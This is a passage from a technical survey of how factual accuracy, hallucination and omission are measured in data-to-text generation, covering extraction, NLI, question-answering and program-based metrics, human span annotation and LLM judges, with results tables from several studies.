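The extractor also misses about 40% of the relations it should find. If it misses false facts as often as true ones, then when a summary contains two false facts, it will miss both about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). In those cases the summary could get a perfect score.

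Relation generation precision was 92% on the journalists' summaries. Some of the other 8% may be real disagreement with the box score, but some is probably extraction error. A small difference between two accurate systems is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate. The template system scored higher, at 99.3%, perhaps partly because its repetitive sentences are easy to extract from.

Wiseman and colleagues also had crowd workers count the facts in each sentence that the box score supported or contradicted. Dividing the supported facts by the total gives a share that is roughly comparable with the extractor's precision. The four neural models here differ in how they copy values from the data and in whether their training included an extra task of reconstructing the records:

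| Text | Correct, according to the extractor | Supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Written by journalists | 92% | 74% |
| Joint copying | 48% | 42% |
| Joint copying with reconstruction | 58% | 56% |
| The same, with an added training penalty | 61% | 68% |
| Conditional copying | 69% | 67% |

The two measures differ by no more than about seven points for the neural models, but by much more for the journalists' texts. One possible reason is that journalists make more complicated statements, which people try to judge but the extractor skips. The human figures come from sentences about only 20 games, so part of the gap may be chance.

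### Accurate texts that say very little

Even with a perfect extractor, a summary that states only one true fact gets a relation generation precision of 100%. Song and colleagues therefore added a separate check of coverage.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this effect in explanations of Formula 1 strategy. A language model splits each explanation into claims, such as the lap on which a driver changed tyres. A program compares each claim with the race data and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Precision is the share of claims that the data support.

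The program can also list the facts that a good explanation of each decision should contain, such as the number of stops and the driver's finishing position. This list is a practical version of D\*, the set of required facts. Recall is the share of the list that the text states correctly, and the F1 score combines the two with the same formula as PARENT. These are the results for explanations in Portuguese:

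| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Claude has the highest F1 score of the six models despite having the lowest precision, and this result is convincing because its recall is so much higher. Grok has the highest precision and the lowest F1, but the evidence for this is weaker because it leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on precision and the five lowest F1 scores are close together. In English, however, Grok had a recall of 0.838 and the best F1 score of the six.

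The choice of extractor still matters. GPT-5.4 mini's English explanations had a precision of 0.820 with a language model as the extractor, but the same model scored 0.640 in another experiment that used handwritten patterns. The two experiments may have used different samples, but a gap that large is a reason not to compare scores from different extractors. When Santillana scored the same texts with two language models from different developers, the systems ranked in the same order. Scores from the pattern-based extractor agreed less closely with the language model's, with correlations of 0.80 for system rankings and 0.50 for individual texts.

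Santillana's metric also passed a basic test, in which template texts containing only true statements scored 1.000 and texts with inserted errors scored 0.593. However, the test used predictable sentences, and the paper leaves a comparison with human judges to future work.

### Testing entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner's metric turns the data into sentences and gives them to a natural language inference (NLI) model together with the generated text. They used RoBERTa, a neural language model that other researchers had already trained to label pairs of ordinary English texts, and did not train it further on restaurant data or any other data-to-text domain.

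A simple template turns each triple into a sentence. The eight templates for E2E are handwritten, and most of those for WebNLG come from its single-triple training examples. Predicates without their own template use a general one: "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]."

Take their sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", written from data that call Blue Spice a pub in that area. To find omissions, the metric uses the text as the premise and tests each fact separately. To find hallucinations, it joins all the facts into one premise and tests the text. The NLI model gives a probability for each of its three labels:

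| Premise | Does this follow? | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | fact expressed |
| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | hallucination |

A test succeeds only if entailment is the most probable label. The final result here is "omission and hallucination", with a confidence score of 0.04, the lowest of the three entailment probabilities.

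Testing the facts one by one shows which fact is missing from the text. The hallucination test checks the whole text at once, so it doesn't show which words are unsupported. An evaluator could test each sentence separately, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did with chart summaries, but a sentence that starts with "It" may be hard to judge alone.

The example also contains a labelling mistake. The NLI model gives the highest probability to the text contradicting "Blue Spice is a pub", but the right label is "neutral", because plenty of pubs admit children. The metric's result is still correct because it treats both labels as failures. But someone who used the labels to separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations would get this case wrong. Merimi and colleagues' NLI model made a similar mistake when it labelled invented actors as contradictions.

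Dušek and Kasner tested the metric on 13,230 outputs from the E2E challenge, using a handwritten slot-matching script as the standard. The metric and the script each put every text into one of four categories (correct, omission, hallucination, or omission and hallucination), and they agreed on 91% of the texts. Agreement fell to 85% when the metric used only the general template.

The metric agreed with crowd workers on about 77% of 2,230 WebNLG outputs, even though the comparison only distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones. The workers rated outputs from 1 to 3, and an average of 2.5 or more counted as correct.

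They also calculated the correlation between the metric's confidence scores and the human ratings. It was about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, a word-overlap metric that can also match synonyms. The NLI metric therefore followed the ratings less closely than METEOR did, but it doesn't need reference texts, as BLEU and METEOR do.

The human ratings were also imperfect. Dušek and Kasner inspected 100 WebNLG disagreements between the metric and the ratings, and judged the people right in 51 cases and the metric right in 42, with 7 cases unclear or wrong on both sides. In one case, the text correctly stated that a university was in the state of Alba, but its average rating was 2.33, just below the cut-off. Raters also tended to mark down accurate texts that were clumsy or badly organised. If 42% of all disagreements were annotation errors, the metric's real accuracy would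 be about 87%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the metric was right whenever it agreed with people.

For E2E, another 100 disagreements were inspected, and the metric was judged correct in 45 and the script in 34. The script had no pattern for "for all the family", so it marked a description containing that phrase as failing to mention that the restaurant was family-friendly. It also ignored words such as "beautiful", which the NLI model probably recognised as unsupported.

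Some of the metric's mistakes came from its templates. For a book called *Aenir*, the data gave the language as English, and the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language." The NLI model then classified the correct text "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination. In another case, the metric reported an omission because the text called a comic character "asterix" without the database label "(comicsCharacter)".

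A smaller test with expert annotations shows how much the results depend on the wording of the texts. The percentages are the share of texts that each method correctly classified as right or wrong:

| Method | 400 outputs from a neural system | 200 human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten script | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| NLI with a template for each attribute | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| NLI with the general template only | 83.3% | 64.0% |

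Both methods did worse on the more varied human writing, and the NLI metric's performance dropped more. When few texts are wrong, a metric can have high accuracy even if many of the texts it flags are correct. On the system outputs, the version with the general template caught 97% of the faulty texts, but only 36% of the texts it flagged were faulty.

An NLI model processes whole sentences, so it can in principle reject a basketball report with the two scores reversed. Dušek and Kasner did not measure this kind of error separately. The number of triples hardly affected their metric's accuracy, but E2E and WebNLG inputs are all short, and a box score with 628 records would be a much harder premise.

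### Asking the text and the data the same question

Another approach is to check whether a question gets the same answer from the text as from the data. *Data-QuestEval*, by Rebuffel and colleagues, uses one model to write questions and another to answer them. Questions written from the text are answered from the data, and vice versa.

Take the text "Blue Spice is a cheap French restaurant", written from the usual record. The metric might create these questions:

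| Source of the question | Question | Expected answer | Answer from the other side | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Where is Blue Spice? | riverside | no answer in the text | omission |
| The text | What food does Blue Spice serve? | French | Italian, from the data | hallucination |

The score is the average similarity between the expected answers and the answers found. An evaluator can also look at the failed questions to see what went wrong. In one of the paper's real examples, about the asteroid 101 Helena and its discoverer, James Craig Watson, a garbled output said that a "james patson" "died in california". The question "Where did james patson die?" had no answer in the data, so it scored 0.

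The main difficulty was training the two models, because most question-answering datasets are based on ordinary text. Rebuffel and colleagues used an existing model to generate questions about the reference texts in a data-to-text dataset. They paired each question and answer with the structured data for that reference and trained new models on these pairs.

This saves a lot of annotation, but it may carry over the faults of the references. For example, a question about Michael Dahlquist's band would have the answer "Silkworm", although his infobox doesn't mention a band. Training on such pairs could teach the answering model to guess instead of reporting that the data contain no answer.

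Comparing answers is also difficult because a record may give a birthplace as "France" where the text calls the person "French", and an exact comparison would reject this. The metric therefore uses BERTScore to compare answers. But BERTScore also treats related words such as "French" and "Italian" as similar, so it may penalize a contradiction too lightly.

On WebNLG, the metric's correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.735, higher than PARENT's 0.64. A version that compared the text with the reference instead of the data reached 0.71. The correlation on WebNLG was still 0.715 when the metric's models had been trained on E2E restaurant data.

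On WikiBio, the metric was the only one in the comparison with a statistically significant result, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.18. That explains about 3% of the variation in the ratings, so the metric would be a poor way to find the faulty biographies.

The method also depends on which questions the first model generates. If none of them is about the area, the method can't detect that the area is missing or wrong. If a question requires arithmetic, such as adding two players' points, the second model has to calculate correctly.

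### Checking calculations by running a program

Many statements about tables are true even though no cell contains them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, use a medal table as an example:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

"Colombia has 4 medals in total" is true, because 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, but an extraction metric would extract the record (Colombia, medal, 4), fail to find it in the table and count it as a hallucination. The metric would extract nothing from "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico".

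A program can check such claims by doing the calculation. Suppose six basketball teams scored 108, 94, 112, 99, 103 and 101 points, and a text says that most teams scored over 100. In the programming language Python, the check could be:

```
over_100 = teams[teams["points"] > 100]
result = len(over_100) > len(teams) / 2
```

Four of the six teams scored over 100, which is more than half, so the result is true. The arithmetic is now reliable. The remaining risk is that the program doesn't mean the same as the sentence.

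That risk was serious in the first version of this metric. Chen and colleagues trained a parser to search for possible programs and choose the one most likely to match the sentence. They tested it on pairs of similar sentences, one true and one false, that differed in a word such as "more" or "less". The parser was right 60% of the time and an NLI model trained on tables 65%, where guessing would give 50%. *PLOG* (2022) reports that the NLI model accepted sentences as true too often, and that the parser often chose programs irrelevant to the sentence. An irrelevant program can still return "true". For example, it might check whether Canada won three gold medals when the sentence is about Colombia's total.

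The two metrics also gave very different absolute scores. For a GPT-2-based system that drafted a sentence outline before filling in names and numbers, the parser accepted 45% of the sentences and the NLI model accepted 76%. People judged only slightly more than 20% of the best system's sentences fully correct. Chen and colleagues still considered the metrics useful for development, because they showed the same differences between systems as the human judgments did.

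Language models can now write the programs. In September 2026, Eida and colleagues tested this on statements with "all", "no" and "most" that four models had written about small tables. GPT-5.5 invented 100 tables on subjects such as health care and farming, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Each of the four models wrote 20 statements per table, and then a Python function to check each of its statements. The models saw only the column names while writing the code, so they couldn't build the right answers into it.

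Human annotators then judged the statements for 30 random tables per model, about 2,400 statements in all:

| Model | True, according to the program | True, according to people | Program and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Overall, the programs agreed with people on 91.2% of statements. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the programs rejected a statement that people considered true, and in the other 39 they accepted one that people considered false. People therefore disagreed with about 2% of the programs' acceptances and about 28% of their rejections. An evaluator could trust most acceptances and have a person check the rejections.

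The smallest model made the most mistakes in its code. One of its statements was that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0. The program rejected this because it found a single employee with 3.8, so it had treated "most" as "all". For a claim that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, the program found a farm that used 611 kg and reported it as a violation. In at least eight cases, a program found no violations and still returned "false".

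The better models could handle fine distinctions. gpt-oss-120b had written that most patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200. Its program rejected the statement because it was true of only three patients out of six, which is half rather than most.

These results may be better than evaluators would get in practice. The tables were small, tidy and artificial, and between 5 and 22 of the 100 were excluded for each model because a step failed. Each model also checked its own statements, so the comparison mixes skill at describing tables with skill at writing code. Using the strongest model to check every model's statements would separate the two.

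Running a program to check a claim also requires the relevant data to be in the table. If a text calls Blue Spice vegetarian and the table has no column for that, the program can't test the claim, and a poorly written program may use the wrong column. Checking each statement doesn't reveal what the text left out, either.

### Which errors each metric can detect

In the next table, we assume the patterns, models and programs work as intended. In a "swapped relation", the text contains the right names and values but connects them wrongly.

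| Metric | Addition | Contradiction | Swapped relation | Omission | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot error rate | only for attributes with patterns | yes, for values with patterns | not if it only searches for values | yes | no |
| Extraction of records or claims | only for known types of fact | yes | yes | only with a reference or a list of required facts | only if the data include the result |
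| NLI in both directions | yes | yes, but not reliably separated from additions | in principle | yes, if the required facts are known | unreliably |
| Question answering | if a question covers it | if a question covers it | if a question covers it | if a question covers it | only if the answering model can calculate |
| Running a program | no, if the data have no matching column | yes | yes | no | yes |

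## Human annotators and language models as judges

Researchers test automatic metrics by comparing them with the judgments of people who have read both the text and the data. Many studies ask those people for a single accuracy score, but a score for a 300-word basketball report doesn't show where the errors are. In span annotation, an annotator marks the exact words that are wrong and labels the kind of error.

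### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their six categories (number, name, word, context, not checkable and other) for this kind of annotation. Three people work separately on each basketball report, looking up the game on sports websites. They mark every mistake, label it and give a correction if they can. One annotated sentence looks like this:

```
The Grizzlies had a strong [word] first half where they
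out-scored [word] the Suns 59 [number: 46] - 42 [number: 52].
```

The Suns actually led 52–46 at half-time. The sentence gets one basic fact wrong, which team was ahead, but it counts as four errors because each wrong word or number is a separate error under the rules.

A researcher then merges the three versions and keeps the errors that at least two annotators found. Thomson and Reiter ask whether a statement is true, rather than whether the data support it, because they think this is closer to what users want. Judging truth is also easier for basketball fans, who don't have to check whether a fact they know was in the system's input.

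Finding suitable annotators was difficult. Eighteen crowd workers took a qualification test that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Ten made no effort and four tried but failed. Of the four who passed, three went on to annotate 21 stories by three neural systems. Each story cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story. These included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words and 19 context errors. Thomson and Reiter estimate that published sports stories would need to average fewer than one error each, and that medical reports used for clinical decisions would need to average fewer than 0.001.

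Agreement on the type of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79. All three annotators found and gave the same label to 67% of the number errors, but only 36% of the word errors. The most common disagreement was that one annotator hadn't marked the error. Thomson and Reiter inspected these cases and concluded that the annotator had usually missed it.

In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) applied almost the same protocol to 40 RotoWire summaries written by people. They expected few errors, so they planted 355 to keep the annotators alert, and the annotators found 94% of them. The annotators also found 63 real errors, or about 1.6 per summary. One journalist had swapped two digits and credited a player with 43 minutes on the court instead of 34.

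The neural systems averaged 17 to 24 errors per text in a larger sample of 90 texts. But the human-written summaries contained more uncheckable statements, 3.25 per text compared with about one in the neural texts. Thomson and colleagues think this is because journalists had first-hand information about the games. Counting uncheckable statements as errors would therefore make the journalists look less accurate than they were.

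### Cheaper methods in the 2021 shared task

The protocol is too slow and expensive for everyday use, so its designers invited other researchers to find the same errors more cheaply. Thomson and Reiter (2021) describe the results in *Generation Challenges*. Four teams received 60 annotated texts for development, and the organisers tested their methods on another 30, which contained 622 errors. Recall is the share of those errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that the human annotators had also marked.

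| Method | How it works | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, hybrid | a program highlights possible errors and one person decides | 84% | 88% |
| Charles-UPF | a language model compares each sentence with facts from the data | 69% | 76% |
| NIJL | rules and a classifier, which also use the reference text | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, program only | rules and classifiers | 50% | 33% |
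| Eurecom | extracts claims and looks them up in the data | 8% | 31% |

The hybrid method was about as good at finding errors as one of the original annotators working alone. Thomson and colleagues later calculated that each of those three annotators had found 82% to 87% of the listed errors. The highlighting therefore seems to have saved time without making the annotator much more accurate.

The methods differed greatly in which errors they could find. This table shows recall by type for the hybrid method and two of the automatic ones:

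| Error type | Laval, hybrid | Charles-UPF | Laval, program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 92% | 75% | 59% |
| Number | 86% | 78% | 44% |
| Word | 68% | 51% | 36% |
| Context | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Not checkable | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No automatic method found any context errors. The Charles-UPF system checks sentences one at a time, so it can't detect that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the other team. Laval's program found half of the uncheckable statements, but only 19% of the statements it flagged as uncheckable were. The person who used its highlights identified fewer uncheckable statements than the program did.

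Of the 622 errors, 84 went undetected by every automatic method. Only 27 of these were simple mistakes, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, such as the claim that the Nets started well by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases the text called someone the "only other" player to reach ten points. To check that, a program has to look up every player on the team and work out which ones the text has already mentioned.

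Thomson and Reiter warn that such errors could become a larger share of all errors as systems stop making simple ones. The shared task covered systems published between 2017 and 2020, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Difficult comparisons and misleading contexts are still useful tests for a new checking method.

The annotations also showed that Wiseman and colleagues' relation generation metric misses most errors. On the first 21 stories, Thomson and Reiter found that it detected 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect the other types. Two of the neural systems scored above 87% on relation generation, yet their texts averaged 17 and 19 errors.

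### How other studies use human judges

Few human evaluations are as thorough. Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summarization and nine on data-to-text generation. Annotators assigned categories in 28 of the 64 evaluations, gave ratings on a scale in 14, and marked spans in only 12.

Five evaluations gave no definition of hallucination. Most of the others compared the output with its source, seven compared it with outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators compared it with. Twenty-four definitions treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, and 20 divided it into several types.

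One medical definition included "missing or incorrect information" that could lead to errors in treatment, so a discharge summary that left out a drug could count as containing a hallucination. Another definition gave a text a score of 0 if it contained "no stuff that is not factual", so the same summary would score 0. Hallucination rates from these two studies would not be comparable, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

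Twenty-seven evaluations reported no measure of agreement between annotators. Of these, one used only one annotator per text, and seven didn't report how many they used. Among the evaluations that did report agreement, it was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers with low agreement may have chosen not to report it, perhaps because they feared reviewers would reject their papers.

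Low agreement between annotators doesn't always mean careless work. The task may be subjective, or the texts may be ambiguous. Readers can judge the cause only if the researchers also describe how they trained and checked their annotators, and just 22 of the evaluations described any such checks.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common. The share of hallucination papers that mentioned it fell from 64% in 2019 to 44% in 2024. The number of papers using language models as judges rose from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024.

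### Language models as span annotators

Kasner and colleagues tested whether language models could do the more detailed job of marking the spans of text that contain errors. They used 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, all generated from newly downloaded data. The six error categories were contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other.

Each model received the data, the text and the guidelines written for human annotators. It returned a list of errors, each with a short reason, the exact words at fault and a category. A program then located them in the text. In a smaller trial, removing the detailed guidelines made the annotations worse, while adding worked examples didn't consistently improve them.

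For comparison, the researchers recruited crowd workers through a qualification test, which 50 of 230 people passed. They then measured how much the models' spans overlapped with the workers' spans. If a worker marks "winds will remain strong" (24 characters) and a model marks only "remain strong" (13 characters), all of the model's span lies inside the worker's span, so its precision is 1. It covers 13 of the worker's 24 characters, so its recall is 0.54. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.70. A stricter version gives credit only if the categories also match.

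| Annotator | F1 with crowd workers, any category | F1, same category | Texts with at least one marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.46 | 0.33 | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.30 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.46 | 0.28 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 93% |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 71% |

These scores look low, but the crowd workers didn't agree closely with each other either. On the texts that two workers annotated, the scores of the top three models in the table mostly matched or exceeded the average agreement between workers.

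The last column shows how much an error rate depends on the annotator. GPT-4o found errors in 95% of the texts and DeepSeek-R1 in 56% of the same texts. The finding that small models from 2023 made errors in about 80% of their texts may also depend on the annotator.

Kasner and colleagues also judged individual annotations, without knowing which model had made them. For data-to-text generation, they considered 52 of 108 model annotations fully correct and 26 plainly incorrect. Most of the others were partly correct or had the wrong category. Of the crowd workers' 108 annotations, 49 were correct and 31 were incorrect. The difference is too small to show that the models were better.

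The models' accuracy varied a lot, with Gemini right in 12 of 18 cases and GPT-4o in five. Some models marked rounded numbers as misleading or wrongly stated that the data contained no wind speeds. GPT-4o occasionally marked a correct passage as an error and then explained that the passage agreed with the data.

These percentages may not reflect normal use, because the researchers took the same number of annotations from each category for every model. Rare categories therefore counted as much as common ones. Also, only one researcher judged each annotation.

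The difference in cost is much clearer. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude and $3.60 with o3-mini. A worker took about 129 seconds per text and o3-mini took 22. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well annotate better. Kasner and colleagues advise checking a model against an expert-annotated sample before using it with new categories or guidelines.

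### What a gold standard means when annotators disagree

A low F1 score can result from errors in the human annotations as well as in the model's. In the study by Kasner and colleagues, the model annotations that the researchers judged correct overlapped only 24% with the crowd workers' annotations of the same category, and 51% when category was ignored. A model could therefore lose points for finding a real error that the workers had missed.

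Annotators with more expertise also disagreed. Seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, and their average F1 score with each other was only 0.44, so annotations that matched any one researcher's perfectly would still have matched the others' poorly.

The basketball annotations are a stronger standard. Thomson and colleagues had four people recheck 796 of the 1,836 errors on the shared task's list, those on which the original annotators hadn't agreed exactly. Counting the other 1,040 as valid, they found 98% of the list to be correct. The check was not fully independent, since three of the four people were the original annotators, although they couldn't see their earlier answers.

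The recall of 82% to 87% for single annotators is also somewhat inflated. An error usually had to be found by two of the three people to get on the list, so errors noticed by only one person or by nobody mostly don't lower anyone's recall.

Annotators probably agree more easily on basketball statistics than on whether a phone description is misleading or incoherent. For 697 of the 796 rechecked errors, all four people thought that others would not dispute their answer. Combining several annotators works well when most disagreements come from someone overlooking a clear mistake.

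Human annotation works less well when a sentence has no clear intended meaning. One generated basketball report named "Dwyane Dragic", who doesn't exist, as the "only other Raptor" to score at least ten points. Two annotators took this to mean Goran Dragic, who played for the opposing team, and marked seven errors. The third took it to mean Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors, and marked nine. The annotation rules favor the interpretation with fewer errors, but Thomson and colleagues doubt that either is simply correct.

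Annotators sometimes disagree because they define a word differently, even when the facts are clear. They disagreed about a sentence that praised a team's "frontcourt" because some thought the word meant two players and others thought it meant three. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary, but annotators who thought they already knew a word didn't look it up.

A gold standard is therefore best understood as a record of what careful people agreed on under particular rules. All three annotators agreed that the Dragic sentence was wrong, so an evaluator could safely test whether a metric flags it, but not whether the metric reports exactly seven errors. To compare two systems, an evaluator could calculate the results separately for each annotator. If the same system scores higher every time, the disagreements don't affect the conclusion.

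### Missing facts have no words to mark

The sentence "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant" omits the restaurant's area, but none of its words are wrong, so an annotator has no span to mark. Kasner and colleagues list omissions among the things span annotation handles badly, and recommend combining it with other methods.

Their "misleading" category catches some omissions because it covers statements that are technically true but leave out important information. If a forecast says that Tuesday will start dry but doesn't mention the storm expected at noon, an annotator can mark the phrase about Tuesday. If the forecast doesn't mention Tuesday at all, the annotator has no phrase to mark.

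The simplest addition is a checklist of required facts, written before anyone reads the outputs. Suppose the data say that the Rockets beat the Celtics 108–94 and that a player called Smith led the scoring with 31 points. A system writes "The Rockets beat the Celtics 108–98." The annotator could fill in the checklist like this:

| Required fact | Result |
|---|---|
| The Rockets won | correct |
| The Rockets scored 108 points | correct |
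| The Celtics scored 94 points | wrong |
| Smith was the top scorer, with 31 points | missing |

Two of the four facts are correct, one is wrong and one is missing. Recording "wrong" separately from "missing" avoids counting the Celtics' score as both a hallucination and an omission. The checklist can't replace span annotation, because it wouldn't catch an invented injury or a false claim about the next game.

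For basketball reports, it is hard to decide which facts belong on the list. Thomson and Reiter mention the Pyramid method, a 2004 technique for checking whether summaries contain the expected content. The method takes that content from several human-written summaries and gives more weight to facts that more of the writers included. It depends less on one journalist's taste, but it requires several human-written texts for every input.

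Thomson and colleagues don't count missing content as an accuracy error in long reports. A 300-word text can't include 1,000 data points, so they consider the choice of facts a separate question. This is reasonable as long as someone also evaluates the choice of facts.

### Why error counts differ from harm

Counting errors gives every mistake the same weight, but the consequences of a mistake depend on the subject. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write weather descriptions in Spanish for Galicia, a region of Spain. Each input table had one of 20 values, such as "showers" or "fog", for each of 32 zones in each of three parts of the day. They used a program to find mismatches between the tables and the generated texts, then asked a meteorologist to rate how serious the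 hallucinations were.

In one case, the table listed showers and the text added that hail might accompany them. "Hail" was one of the 20 possible values but didn't appear in the table, so a strict evaluator could reasonably count this as a hallucination. The meteorologist rated it acceptable because occasional hail is possible when the whole region has rainy weather.

Suppose another system writes "clear skies" for an afternoon when the table lists a storm. Each forecast contains one hallucination, but people who rely on the second could go out to sea in dangerous weather.

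The rating applies to that text, not to the system's general behaviour. The example doesn't show that the model added hail because it had learned when hail is likely. It might add hail just as easily when a meteorologist would call it absurd. A developer who wants to fix the system should therefore still count the addition, even if it did no harm this time.

The study's severity ratings also cover only hallucinations, although its program checked for omissions too. The ratings would therefore exclude an omission like the one in van Deemter's example, a forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane.

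Thomson and colleagues suggest adding a severity label to each marked span. They cite a protocol for medical summaries that separates critical errors from non-critical ones. The size of a numerical error isn't a reliable guide to its severity. In one of their basketball examples, a player had nine rebounds, so "eight" and "ten" are both wrong by one. But "ten" could change the reader's view of the whole performance, because it can give the player a "double-double", a recognised achievement that requires at least ten in two statistics.

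They also suggest asking annotators whether an error would reduce their trust in the system. Readers might forgive a report that calls a strong performance "very strong", but not one that gets the number of points wrong. This would measure something slightly different from harm, because a reader who doesn't notice a dangerous error has no reason to lose trust.

### Whether judges can separate accuracy from style

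Annotators can also mark a text down for the wrong reason, which a severity scale doesn't prevent. Dušek and Kasner found that WebNLG raters sometimes marked down accurate texts for clumsy wording. If this were common, human scores would understate the accuracy of systems that write badly.

The GEM 2024 shared task provides a good test, because its rule-based system, RDFpyrealb, writes awkwardly. Sedoc and colleagues gave their crowd workers and their four LLM judges the same instructions. These are the average scores from 1 to 7 for the English texts based on DBpedia, the source of WebNLG's data:

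| System | No omissions: people | No omissions: LLM judges | Fluency: people | Fluency: LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.75 | 6.78 | 5.89 | 6.93 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.72 | 6.81 | 4.81 | 6.11 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.48 | 6.55 | 5.73 | 6.91 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.44 | 6.54 | 5.82 | 6.92 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.33 | 6.16 | 6.12 | 6.97 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.77 | 6.18 | 5.29 | 6.81 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.59 | 5.71 | 5.25 | 6.73 |

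People rated RDFpyrealb the least fluent of the seven systems by a wide margin, but its score for omissions was statistically tied with the best. They rated DCU-ADAPT-modPB the most fluent but placed it fifth for omissions. People can therefore distinguish fluency from omissions, at least when evaluators ask about each separately and average many ratings.

This is consistent with the WebNLG finding. Dušek and Kasner looked at individual texts and used a cut-off to decide which counted as correct. A small penalty for bad grammar can push an accurate text below that cut-off but hardly change a system's average over hundreds of texts. The table also doesn't rule out the small overall effect that Sedoc and colleagues suspect.

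Span annotation can reduce the problem, because an annotator who dislikes a phrase can label it "incoherent" instead of lowering an accuracy score. But the labels aren't always reliable. In the study by Kasner and colleagues, language models sometimes found a real contradiction but labelled it "incoherent".

In the GEM results, the language models ranked the seven systems for fluency in the same order as people did. For omissions, the two rankings differed only by two swaps between neighbouring systems. Three of the four models ran on paid services, which together cost less than $60 for 11,520 English and Spanish texts.

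The scores themselves were much less similar. In the table, the LLM judges' averages are 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than people's. If a company required an average of at least 6 for omissions, six of the seven systems would pass with the LLM judges' scores and none would pass with people's. The LLM judges' scores are therefore more useful for ranking systems than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

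Judges can agree on rankings and still treat some kinds of input unfairly, as Kochelka and colleagues' two judges showed when they disagreed on counterfactual data.
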